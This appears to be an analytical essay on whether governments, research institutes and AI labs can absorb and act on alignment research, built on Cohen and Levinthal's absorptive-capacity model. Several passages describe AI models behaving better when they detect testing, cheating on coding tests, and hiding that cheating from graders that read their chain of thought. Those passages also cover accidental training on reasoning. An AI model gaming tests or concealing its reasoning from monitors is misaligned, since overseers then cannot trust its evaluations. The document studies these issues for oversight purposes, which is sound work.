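# Absorptive capacity of governments and AI labs for technical alignment findings

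## What absorptive capacity means and which organisations are in question

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. The term comes from the study of business firms, where it helps explain why some companies profit from outside research and others with access to the same research do not. Organisations seem to differ in a similar way in their use of research on AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Anyone can read much of this research for free, but far fewer organisations can act on it, for example by changing a training run, a safety test or a legal requirement in response to a paper on how a model hides its mistakes.

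*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, said that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods and called for standards and policies to bring practice up to the state of the art. Its remedies mostly addressed developers' motives, through stronger incentives and more accountability. There is therefore good reason to think that known safety methods go unused, but much less evidence of how often this is because nobody in the organisation understood them. Governments are usually judged more harshly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described many of them as lacking the technical understanding to police the technology, though this is a reporter's passing judgement, unsupported by measurement.

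### The 1990 definition

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave the concept its standard definition. A firm has absorptive capacity to the extent that it can see when knowledge from outside is valuable, take that knowledge in, and use it for "commercial ends". Cohen and Levinthal argued that all three abilities depend largely on prior related knowledge, meaning what the firm's people already know that lets them judge and learn new work in the same area. This knowledge can range from basic skills or a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field. They also built a formal model of how much a firm should spend on research when that spending improves its ability to learn from others.

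"Commercial ends" does not describe a ministry's work well, and later writers have widened the phrase. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutional learning, extends absorptive capacity to public institutions and notes that a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026) applies the concept to the American agencies that oversee gene therapies and self-driving vehicles. For a public body, the third ability is therefore applying outside knowledge to the decisions it exists to make.

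### One finding, followed through the three steps

An alignment finding is a technical result about whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, how to make them do so, or how to check that they do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. For instance, training a model on human approval teaches it useful behaviour, but too much of that training can make it flattering or deceptive. Monitors that read a model's internal computations can detect deception efficiently but are still unreliable. A measurement of how much a chatbot would help a novice build a weapon is not an alignment finding, because the harmful aim is the user's.

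In an invented example, a university group examines a common test in which evaluators give a model the chance to break a rule and count how often it does so. In openly available models, the group finds an internal signal that tracks whether the model is in a test. The models break the rule 2% of the time normally and 11% of the time when the group suppresses the signal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that real models now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

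Suppose the paper reaches an AI lab. Recognition happens when somebody who knows how the company tests its models reads the abstract and sees that the company's own reassuring figure may be too low. The title may mention only a technique and the name of a small open model, so the reader has to make the connection. Assimilation takes longer, because engineers have to repeat the experiment on the company's model, which is much larger than the ones in the paper, and check whether suppressing the signal damaged the model more generally. If it did, the extra rule-breaking could be a side effect of the damage, unrelated to the test. Application comes when the company adds the procedure to its pre-release tests, changes how it trains the model, or delays a release because the corrected figure is too high.

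The same paper reaches a regulator that trains no models but holds a developer's safety report that cites a figure from the old test. Recognition means that an official connects the paper with that report. To assimilate the finding, the official must be able to judge whether a result from small open models is likely to hold for a large closed one, but does not need to rebuild the experiment. The developer will probably reply that suppressing the signal simply breaks the model. That reply could be correct or evasive, and somebody at the regulator has to know which follow-up experiment would settle the question. Application means formally requesting new test results or demanding that the developer fix the problem.

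If the organisation fails at any of the three steps, an outsider sees only that its decision did not change. But an organisation may also act on a finding it only partly understands. For example, a regulator that missed the point about damage could order every developer to run the new test in a form that yields meaningless numbers.

*Position*, a paper on the technical needs of AI governance (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration misjudged the software behind the Boeing 737 crashes. The agency's engineers did not fully understand the software's risks, and it was placed in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. The paper also lists limited resources and industry pressure among the causes, so the case supports the importance of expertise but does not isolate its effect.

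### What counts as direct use

Direct use occurs when a finding changes a specific decision, such as the choice of a training method, a test, a rule or an enforcement step. The National Research Council called this instrumental use in *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review of how American policymakers use social science. The review distinguished it from conceptual use, where research changes how people think about a problem, and from tactical and symbolic uses, which include citing evidence for a position somebody already holds. In practice these categories overlap, and officials often cannot say which kind of use they made of a study.

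The council also concluded that direct use of research is uncommon. By one estimate it cited, evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. Most policy decisions involve many people, and research competes with values, coalitions and other people's expectations. A regulator that ignores an alignment finding may therefore be behaving as public bodies ordinarily do, whether or not it has experts.

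The council allowed some exceptions, including the clinician who reads the evidence and picks a treatment. A lab engineering team that is free to choose its own training method is more like that clinician than like a legislature. Labs can therefore be expected to use research more directly than governments do, even if their staff are equally good, and simply comparing how often each acts on research would be a poor measure of their expertise.

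### Three kinds of organisation

The natural users of alignment findings are regulators with legal powers, government research institutes without such powers, and AI labs. Applying a finding means something different for each.

The clearest example of a regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risk, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as escalating, with room for structured dialogue. If a developer offers commitments in such a dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission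 can make them binding.

A finding could influence the office's work at any of these points. It could prompt a sharper question in a "technical compliance dialogue", the informal exchange that the Commission says it prefers to use first. It could also change the documents that the office demands, the way it designs an evaluation, or the remedy it requires. Most of this involves no fine, so looking only at penalties would miss most of the direct use. The work also depends on expertise, because officials need it to ask good questions in a technical dialogue. A few months before the powers took effect, Christoph judged the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate.

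Government research institutes study and test AI systems but have no power to compel anyone. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The department also argued that governments need their own technical expertise, partly because outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own systems. The institute now tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers, funds outside research and works with companies on their safety decisions.

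Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and evaluations among the centre's tasks, and emphasises demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Alignment is less central to that remit, although the centre's researchers have written about models that cheat on evaluations.

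An institute applies a finding by changing what it controls: how it tests models, which research it funds, or what it advises. UK AISI would be using the finding directly if it added the signal-suppressing step to its own tests, but not if it told a minister about the paper and nothing further happened. If a company changes a model after seeing the institute's results, the company made that decision, even if the understanding behind it came from the institute.

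AI labs have the most direct control over AI systems. Frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models, decide how to train a system, what to test before release, whether to release it and which monitors to run afterwards. A lab can change any of these decisions in response to a paper one of its engineers read last week, without needing a statute to authorise the change.

Some of these decisions now have a written procedure. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Many of the commitments require the company to add specified safeguards if a model crosses a danger threshold. Most of the frameworks are poorly suited to handling alignment findings. In the report's comparison of 12 company frameworks,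 only those of Google, xAI and Naver name misalignment or loss of control among the risks they cover; the others concentrate on misuse and on hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research. A lab whose framework doesn't name these risks can still act on a finding about deceptive behaviour, for example, but someone has to bring it to the right team because no threshold will trigger the discussion.

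### The argument from thin expertise

We can use these definitions to build a simple explanation of why alignment research goes unused. It has four numbered premises, the last of which should follow from the others, and each raises a question that needs its own evidence.

1. **Direct use of an alignment finding requires all three steps: recognition, assimilation and application.** The question is whether application comes more or less automatically once people understand a finding, or whether it is a separate ability that a well-informed organisation can lack.

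2. **Each step needs people inside the organisation who have related knowledge.** Cohen and Levinthal thought so, and doubted that a firm could simply buy the capacity when it had to mesh with the firm's other work. Their subject was commercial innovation, however. One has to ask why the knowledge must sit inside at all, and how far consultants, a shared institute or easier tools could replace it.

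3. **Many governments and some labs have too few such people.** This is a matter of counting, and also of deciding how many would be enough. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how prepared governments were to govern AI. For labs, the question is how unequally they share the capacity to do and follow alignment research.

4. **So much alignment research is of no direct use to the organisations its authors hope to reach.** Even with the first three premises granted, the size of the effect depends on which organisations are short of people. If the few labs that train the most capable models are well staffed, a finding might still shape the decisions that matter most while dozens of governments could do nothing with it. There are rival explanations as well. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models, as Bengio and colleagues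 note in the International AI Safety Report; an institute may lack the authority to act on what it knows; and a company may understand a finding perfectly well and prefer to ship. What evidence would distinguish a shortage of expertise from each of these?

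## Why using outside research takes expertise inside

Premise 2 was that each step of using a finding needs people inside the organisation with related knowledge. The case for it comes mainly from two papers about American manufacturers. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) built a mathematical model in which a firm's own research helps it learn from everyone else's. Their better-known 1990 paper drew on psychology and studies of industrial laboratories to explain why learning should work that way.

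### How people take in new technical material

Cohen and Levinthal began with a view of individual memory in which people store a new idea by linking it to concepts they already hold. Someone with more concepts, sorted into finer categories, can make more of these links. The links also help that person recall the idea later and use it in an unfamiliar setting. Without them, a person can memorise a term and still be unable to use it.

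In an experiment by Anderson, Farrell and Sauers, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. This was partly because the Pascal students better understood what the programming concepts meant. Psychologists have disagreed about why prior knowledge helps in cases like this. Practice may improve the skill of learning itself, or, as Estes suggested, experienced learners may have less left to learn.

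People with the same access to a paper may not be equally able to use it. In the earlier example of an invented paper on suppressing a model's internal test signal, an engineer who has edited model internals before will look first for a control experiment that rules out damage to the model. An official who has never trained a model may read about the control without seeing why it is there.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that brief exposure does not close this gap. They cite Harlow's work on learning, which suggested that people who stop practising one type of problem before they have reliably mastered it carry little over to the next. By that reasoning, a two-day course in machine learning would do little to help an official judge an alignment paper. Expertise also changes slowly, because people learn best when new material is close to what they already know. When nobody can predict which field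 the next useful result will come from, a person with a varied background is more likely to connect it to something familiar.

### From individuals to the organisation

An organisation's absorptive capacity depends on more than what its staff know, because somebody also has to get that knowledge to whoever makes the decision. Often this is a gatekeeper, a staff member who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues. Gatekeepers matter most when most of the staff would struggle to understand the research. When it is close to their daily work, staff can read it themselves, and a gatekeeper mainly saves them time.

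Even a good gatekeeper needs colleagues who can understand the translation. Suppose a regulator's only machine-learning specialist reads the invented paper and tells a lawyer that a developer's test may understate rule-breaking. The lawyer, who knows little about such tests, drafts a request for "all relevant evaluation results". The developer can comply in full without running the new experiment. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that the whole group needs some relevant background, and possibly a lot if its members specialise in very different fields.

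A single gatekeeper also works poorly when a field is changing quickly and unpredictably, because it may be unclear which team should receive a result, and one person will not always guess correctly. Cohen and Levinthal recommended exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work in such cases, so that a finding is more likely to reach somebody who can use it.

A shared vocabulary lets colleagues explain things to each other quickly, and specialists with nothing in common cannot follow one another. But if colleagues all have the same specialised training, they may become worse at learning from anyone else. Katz and Allen found that the longer a research project group had been together, the less its members communicated with outsiders and with other groups in the same company. At the extreme, a group dismisses ideas because they come from elsewhere, which managers call the "not-invented-here"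 syndrome.

Cohen and Levinthal therefore wanted staff to share enough knowledge to talk to each other, while plenty of other knowledge is held by only some of them. Staff should also know who else knows what, inside and outside the organisation. Cohen and Levinthal's examples include Japanese companies that moved research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time. They also cite Clark and Fujimoto's work, which linked faster product development to close contact between departments. Development tends to run into more trouble when one department just hands a design to the next.

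In AI, these two risks probably affect different organisations. A lab whose staff all trained in the same few methods can discuss a new result efficiently, but it might overlook one from an academic group that uses different vocabulary. A ministry with one machine-learning specialist among fifty lawyers has diverse expertise but very little shared knowledge.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could get the expertise it lacked through new hires, consultants or the purchase of another company, because some of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, such as its routines, peculiar requirements and outside contacts. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and people acquire it by working there. Lee and Allen had found that new technical staff took considerable time to become integrated into a firm, particularly those who worked on developing products and processes. Vyssotsky, a Bell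 Labs manager, similarly argued for keeping the laboratory inside the Bell telephone company because its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the company's problems.

Recognizing and applying outside research seem to require insiders more than assimilating it does. A contractor could assimilate the invented paper for a regulator by rerunning the experiment and reporting whether the model had been damaged. But the contractor would be less likely to know that page 40 of a particular safety report relies on the older test, or what the regulator can legally demand and by when.

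### How early neglect can become permanent

Because learning builds on earlier learning, an organisation that starts late has to invest more to reach the same level, and it is also worse at noticing that it should start. People who know a field can use its intermediate results to update their expectations about what is coming, whereas outsiders may miss the significance of those results. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal called lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable.

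A firm can be locked out of a field without anyone behaving foolishly. At first it sees little promise in the field and spends its money elsewhere. Later it still sees little promise, because it lacks the people who would have recognised the early signs. By the time the field's importance is obvious to everyone, catching up may cost more than it is worth to that firm. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the not-invented-here syndrome is sometimes a form of lockout, in which staff reject ideas that are too far from what they know for them to appreciate.

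A firm's ambitions can reinforce this pattern. Firms with a lot of expertise tend to set goals based on what the technology now makes possible, so they keep exploring. Firms with little expertise tend to look for something new only after they fail on some other measure, such as profit. Cohen and Levinthal gave Hewlett-Packard and Sony as examples of the first kind. They also pointed to the calculator industry, where a number of firms left the market when electronic parts replaced electromechanical ones.

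These are arguments with examples, and the 1990 paper did not test lockout statistically. In *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994), Cohen and Levinthal modelled how a firm decides to invest in absorptive capacity over time, including how past investment affects later choices. A 1997 reply, *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"*, praised the idea but found inconsistencies in the mathematics. It also objected that the model left out a firm's ability to defend itself against an outside technology. This omission is relevant to a safety regulator because much of the value of understanding AI research lies in preventing harm.

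Growth economists have found that being behind can both help and hinder a country trying to catch up. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe an "advantage of backwardness": a country far behind the technological frontier makes a bigger jump each time it copies something from the frontier. But the further behind it is, the more skilled workers it may need to do the copying, and skilled workers tend to move to places that already have many of them. In one study of US states that they cite, this migration accounted for nearly 40% of the total effect of education spending on growth. Similarly, a country that opens an AI institute today can reuse tests and software that the first institutes had to write, but it also has to persuade researchers to join an office where they would have few peers. Latecomers therefore face a real risk of being locked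 out, but this literature does not show that lockout is inevitable.

### The model, term by term

The Cohen and Levinthal model of 1989 describes how much useful knowledge a firm ends up with, counting both what it discovers and what it learns from others:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_others + T)

- **z** is the firm's total addition to its stock of useful technical knowledge.
- **M** is the firm's own research.
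- **ΣM_others** is all the research done by its competitors.
- **θ** is the fraction of competitors' research that leaks out, from 0 (total secrecy) to 1 (everything becomes public). Economists call this leakage a spillover.
- **T** is knowledge from outside the industry, such as work by universities and government laboratories.
- **γ** is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of all this available outside knowledge that it can actually use. It also lies between 0 and 1.

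What makes the model unusual is that γ is not fixed. It rises with M, the firm's own research, and falls as the field becomes harder to learn. Research therefore pays twice, once through the discoveries it produces and again through the outside work it allows the firm to use. One more unit of M adds

1 + γ′(θ·ΣM_others + T)

to the firm's knowledge, where γ′ is the increase in γ that the extra unit brings about. If outside knowledge were free to anyone who wanted it, γ would always equal 1, γ′ would be 0, and the second benefit would disappear.

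Cohen and Levinthal listed several things that make a field hard to learn. Findings may be complex, or aimed at somebody else's problems. They may build heavily on earlier findings, or arrive so quickly that keeping up takes a large staff. Some of the knowledge may never have been written down. For a regulator, much alignment research fits the first four descriptions, since machine-learning researchers write it for one another and the methods change from year to year. Unwritten knowledge is less of a problem, because many groups publish their code with their papers.

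The model also changed how economists thought about spillovers. The traditional view was that leakage discourages research: why pay for a discovery that competitors will get for nothing? Cohen and Levinthal kept this effect but added another in the opposite direction. When θ rises, competitors learn more from the firm, which reduces its profits. But the firm can also learn more from them, provided that it does enough research of its own to understand what they have found. The gain from one more unit of research is then

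(profit per unit of own knowledge) × [1 + γ′(θ·ΣM_others + T)] − (loss per unit of rivals' knowledge) × θ·Σγ_others

where Σγ_others adds up the absorptive capacities of the rivals. A larger θ increases both parts. The first can grow faster when learning is difficult, because own research then does more to raise γ and because rivals find it harder to absorb what leaks. It can also do so when the firm loses little from its rivals' progress. In those conditions, more openness leads firms to do more research.

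### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that γ = M/(M + k), where k measures how hard the field is to learn, and that 200 units of outside findings are available. One organisation does 100 units of its own research and another does 5.

| Own research (M) | Difficulty (k) | Share absorbed (γ) | Findings absorbed out of 200 | Gain in findings absorbed from one more unit of M |
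|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 83% | 167 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 40 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 56% | 111 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 80 | 6% | 12 | 2.2 |

The larger organisation absorbs about four times as much as the smaller one in the easier field and more than nine times as much in the harder field, although the same 200 units are available to both. The smaller organisation would need 20 units of its own research, four times what it has, to absorb 40 units in the harder field.

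Cohen and Levinthal's original model assumed that greater difficulty always increases the marginal value of a firm's own research. With M/(M + k), it does so only where M exceeds k. In the last column, as k goes from 20 to 80, the value of one more unit rises from 0.28 to 0.49 for the large organisation but falls from 6.2 to 2.2 for the small one.

The formula M/(M + k) may be more realistic on this point than the original assumption that a group's own research matters more for learning as the field gets harder. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, argued that this assumption fails in very hard fields. Own research cannot improve absorption when absorption is either effortless or impossible, so its value for learning must rise with difficulty at first and then fall. They credit a 2002 model by Martin with avoiding the problem, and Martin's formula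 is M/(M + k) in different notation. When the field gets harder, a ministry with hardly any technical staff has more reason to hire another expert under the original assumption, but less under the alternative, because one more person would still understand very little.

Even so, one more unit of expertise helps the small organisation more than the large one at both levels of difficulty. A single-period model therefore doesn't support lockout. If anything, it suggests that organisations with little expertise should be the keenest to acquire more. The case for lockout depends on what happens over time, and especially on the claim that people without expertise underestimate its value.

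Leahy and Neary also objected that the share a firm absorbs in this model depends only on its own research and not on how much there is to absorb. If the outside findings in the example doubled to 400, with k still at 20, the organisation with 5 units would go from absorbing 40 to absorbing 80. That seems implausible, since the same few people would have twice as much to read. One fix is to double k as well, to 40, in line with Cohen and Levinthal's remark that a faster field needs a larger staff. The small organisation then absorbs about 44 units, a gain of 4, while the large one goes from 167 to about 286. On these assumptions, publishing more research mostly helps organisations that are already well staffed.

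### The test on American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. Testing this required data on research spending and on the kind of knowledge each industry relied on.

Their spending data came from Federal Trade Commission records on 1,719 business units, belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of business, for 1975 to 1977. The outcome was research intensity, defined as company-funded research and development as a percentage of the unit's sales and transfers. Their data on knowledge came from a survey by Levin and colleagues that asked research laboratory managers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business. The managers also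 rated five outside sources of knowledge, and how well patents, secrecy and other methods protected an innovation from imitators.

Cohen and Levinthal then regressed research intensity on the industry averages of these ratings, controlling for demand and the age of the industry's plant. They had no measure of how hard each field was to learn, so they assumed that basic sciences, such as physics and biology, are harder for a firm to use than applied ones, such as metallurgy, because basic scientists rarely have the firm's problems in mind. About a quarter of the firms did no research in at least one of the years, so Cohen and Levinthal checked their results with three statistical methods, one of which included the units that spent nothing.

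The main result matched the prediction. With one of the three methods, each additional point of relevance for a basic field went with research spending that was higher by 0.189% of sales, while each additional point for an applied field went with spending that was lower by 0.080% of sales. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level with all three methods.

Outside sources followed a similar order. Universities, whose work is the least tailored to a firm's needs, had the largest coefficient, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. Only some of the differences between adjacent sources were statistically significant, and only with some of the methods.

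The evidence on spillovers is more mixed. Better protection against imitators was associated with a larger increase in research in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science, as one would expect if spillovers are more useful to firms in fields that are hard to learn. When Cohen and Levinthal looked separately at four industry groups, they found that research intensity in chemicals and electrical equipment was higher where knowledge leaked more, although the result narrowly missed significance in one of the three methods. They did not regard this as a direct test of the model.

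Computer science was an exception because it was classed as an applied field but had a coefficient close to those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field was moving so quickly that firms needed more research to keep up. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs confirmation from other data, but computer science is the field in their data closest to AI.

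These results support premise 2 in that they suggest firms spend as though they needed research in order to learn. They don't show that any firm learned anything, and the spending could have other explanations. For example, industries close to basic science may offer more profitable discoveries, in which case they would spend heavily on research even if learning from others were easy. The controls for demand and plant age only partly address this.

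Later studies came somewhat closer to observing absorption. Leahy and Neary cite supporting evidence from a panel of industries in 13 OECD countries, from individual firms and from pharmaceutical research. They consider a study by Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. It used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure spillovers, and found that the innovators' exports responded more strongly to other firms' research. All of this evidence still concerns companies and their commercial performance.

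### Problems with measuring the concept

Research spending became the usual stand-in for absorptive capacity, partly because firms already reported it. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, reviewed two decades of work and considered this a serious weakness. A budget measures what goes into building an ability but is weak evidence that the ability exists. In studying alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, Lane and Lubatkin found that research spending explained relatively little compared with more direct measures. They examined relative absorptive capacity, the ability of one particular organisation to learn from another, which a total budget cannot capture.

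Researchers have also tended to treat absorptive capacity as a thing that firms have. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, examined 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had come to take for granted both the concept and five assumptions their work depended on. They argued that this had stifled the field, and proposed going back to studying absorptive capacity as a set of processes with causes and results. Otherwise the explanation easily becomes circular: a firm used outside research because it had high absorptive capacity, and the evidence of that capacity is that it used the research.

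Volberda and colleagues found the same neglect of process when they mapped 1,213 publications that cited the 1990 paper. Most of the publications dealt with research spending, patents and other outcomes that are easy to count. Far fewer examined internal matters such as an organisation's structure, its rewards and the role of particular people. Volberda and colleagues noted that little was known about how staff turnover affects absorptive capacity. Very few studies followed organisations long enough to see capacity accumulate or decay, so the evidence for lockout remains thin even among firms. Few studies looked at realised capacity, the ability to turn understood knowledge into changed practice, as opposed to potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand it.

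The same criticism applies to counting machine-learning experts in a government department. One department might employ thirty of them but keep them all in a unit that never sees the documents developers submit. Another might have four who sit beside the enforcement lawyers and read every safety report. A headcount would wrongly rank the first department higher. A count of zero is still informative, because a department with no such experts has nobody to connect outside research to its work.

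### What carries over to organisations that sell nothing

The account of learning applies most easily to governments, because it concerns human memory and conversation. Like employees of firms, officials learn by linking new ideas to old ones, and they need colleagues who can follow their explanations. Cohen and Levinthal noted that firms build absorptive capacity not only through their own research but also through manufacturing, which teaches staff to recognise useful improvements, and through advanced technical training. For a public body, the nearest equivalent of manufacturing is probably hands-on testing of AI models.

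Cohen and Levinthal argued that organisations often gain absorptive capacity as a by-product of routine work, as long as the outside knowledge is close to that work. This suggests a difference between public bodies that test models and those that only review documents. UK AISI's staff test models every week and should pick up much of what they need to judge a new paper about testing. An office whose routine work is legal review doesn't gain this expertise along the way and would have to pay for it separately. Cohen and Levinthal warned that an organisation in this situation may not even think of making the investment.

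The model's account of incentives applies poorly to government agencies. It assumes that firms choose their research spending to maximise profit, whereas a legislature or finance ministry usually sets an agency's budget. Evidence that manufacturers spend more when learning is hard therefore gives no reason to expect regulators to do the same. The model does become simpler in one respect, because a regulator has no competitors who profit from its discoveries. The loss from spillovers drops out, and only the benefit of learning from others remains.

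The model should suit AI labs better because they sell products, but it also assumes that every addition to a firm's knowledge raises its profits. That is reasonable for a cheaper way to make steel, whereas a company may learn from an alignment finding that its new AI model is unsafe to release, which would lower profits in the short run. Labs might therefore invest less in learning from alignment research than from capabilities research, even if the two are equally hard to understand.

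Lockout could last longer in government than in business. Cohen and Levinthal acknowledged that firms which neglect new technology survive only in forgiving markets. In industries such as semiconductors, only firms that aggressively pursued technical opportunities seemed to survive. Government agencies seldom close for falling behind a scientific field. If they, like some firms, look for new methods only after something goes wrong, a regulator may start building expertise only after an accident which that expertise could have helped prevent.

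## The difference between knowing a finding and acting on it

Premise 1 left open whether an organisation that understands a finding will more or less automatically act on it. *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension* (Zahra and George, 2002) treats understanding and acting as separate abilities, and a firm can be much better at one than the other. AI companies have since provided a well-documented case for testing this idea. Several of them supported the advice not to train models on the models' own written reasoning, and then accidentally trained on it.

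### Potential and realised capacity

Zahra and George called the ability to take in knowledge "potential capacity". It consists of acquisition, which means finding and obtaining outside knowledge, and assimilation, which means analysing and understanding it. Realised capacity consists of transformation, in which the organisation combines the new knowledge with what it already knows and does, and exploitation, in which it builds the result into its operations. They introduced transformation as a new element, which made absorption depend on rearranging a firm's resources and infrastructure as well as on spreading knowledge among its staff.

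In the earlier example of an invented paper on suppressing a model's internal test signal, a lab has acquired and assimilated the finding once its engineers have repeated the experiment on the lab's own model. A lab that stops there knows the finding but has not changed how it tests its models. Transformation starts when the testing team works out how the new procedure fits with its existing tests and which past results it can still trust. The lab exploits the finding once every new model goes through the revised test.

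Zahra and George also proposed a ratio between the two capacities, the "efficiency factor":

η = realised capacity / potential capacity

A firm with a low η understands much more than it uses. Zahra and George expected η to be higher in firms whose staff have good ways of sharing and discussing knowledge. Jimenez-Barrionuevo, Garcia-Morales and Molina (2011), who tested a questionnaire for measuring absorptive capacity, also stressed that a firm can evaluate and acquire outside knowledge without exploiting it.

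The ratio is hard to measure because neither capacity has a natural unit. If we count findings, a lab that understands 20 relevant ones and changes its practice in response to 5 has an η of 0.25. But the lab may have been right not to act on some of the other 15. Google DeepMind's alignment team, for example, once focused its interpretability research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into readable pieces. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team tried the technique on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. That lowers η, though the team seems to have used good judgement. The ratio could also exceed 1 if an organisation acted on findings it hadn't understood.

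### Findings that contradict existing practice

Todorova and Durisin (2007), in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*, objected to the order of the stages. When a new idea fits what people already believe, they can assimilate it with small adjustments. When it doesn't fit, they have to change their beliefs, which Todorova and Durisin called transformation. Transformation is an alternative to assimilation rather than a later stage, because people can't understand an idea that doesn't fit their beliefs until they revise them. An idea may go back and forth between the two processes before anyone can use it.

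Suppose two labs read the invented paper. One already suspects that its models behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so the paper gives it a better way to measure the gap. The other has used the reassuring 2% figure to justify several releases. Its engineers may understand every step of the method and still dismiss the result as a quirk of small models. On Zahra and George's account, the second lab has understood the finding but failed to use it, while on Todorova and Durisin's, it has not finished learning it.

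The 2007 version better fits research that contradicts existing practice, and it suggests a different remedy. More engineers to implement the test would not help the second lab much, because someone first has to persuade its staff that the old figure was misleading. That may be hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence or training. Todorova and Durisin included power relations in their model, and a team that built the old test has something to lose. But their version makes η harder to interpret, because transformation now belongs partly to understanding.

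A similar change of belief happened with written reasoning. Shah and Farquhar recall that, a couple of years before their 2026 summary, the prevailing opinion they heard was that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it reached its answer and is therefore useless for oversight. They disagreed because they thought the unfaithful cases tended to be easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. On hard tasks, they argued, the model needs the written steps, so those steps should be informative. They now see a "tentative industry consensus" that companies should preserve this kind of reasoning. They are describing their own influence, so the credit they take is open to question, but the companies' later statements fit a change of view. Once a company has accepted a finding, the 2002 distinction between understanding and use becomes more helpful.

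### The advice on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the final result, training puts little direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good, and the reasoning may openly mention a plan to cheat. In an early experiment on programming tasks, OpenAI gave an automated monitor access to a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests meant to check the code.

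If a grader also reads the model's reasoning, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by mentioning its cheating less, and no one can tell from the score alone which it has done.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that training directly on a model's written reasoning might make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. It asked developers to measure how well monitors can use the reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. The paper had 41 authors, including 11 from Google DeepMind, 6 from OpenAI and 5 from Anthropic, all writing as individuals. One of its two first authors worked at UK AISI and the other at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

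Korbak and colleagues allowed that a developer might reasonably train on a model's reasoning if this greatly improved alignment and made monitoring only slightly worse. A developer can weigh those effects only if it knows what its graders are reading, so training on the reasoning by accident goes against even this qualified advice.

OpenAI publicly supported monitoring models' chains of thought. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and acknowledged researchers' worry that changes in training could undermine it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, published on 23 April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues called it an important part of the company's safety strategy and released many of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure it.

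These companies had little trouble acquiring the finding, since their own researchers had produced some of the evidence and helped write the advice. The case therefore provides little evidence about how companies learn from outsiders. It is a good test of whether understanding a finding is enough to make a company act on it, because it is hard to think of organisations that understood this one better.

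### Training runs that broke the rule

About two weeks after that release, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been reading the reasoning of models in training. According to Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company had built a system to detect the problem automatically and found these cases by scanning past training runs. For one released model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored at most about 1.5% of the training attempts.

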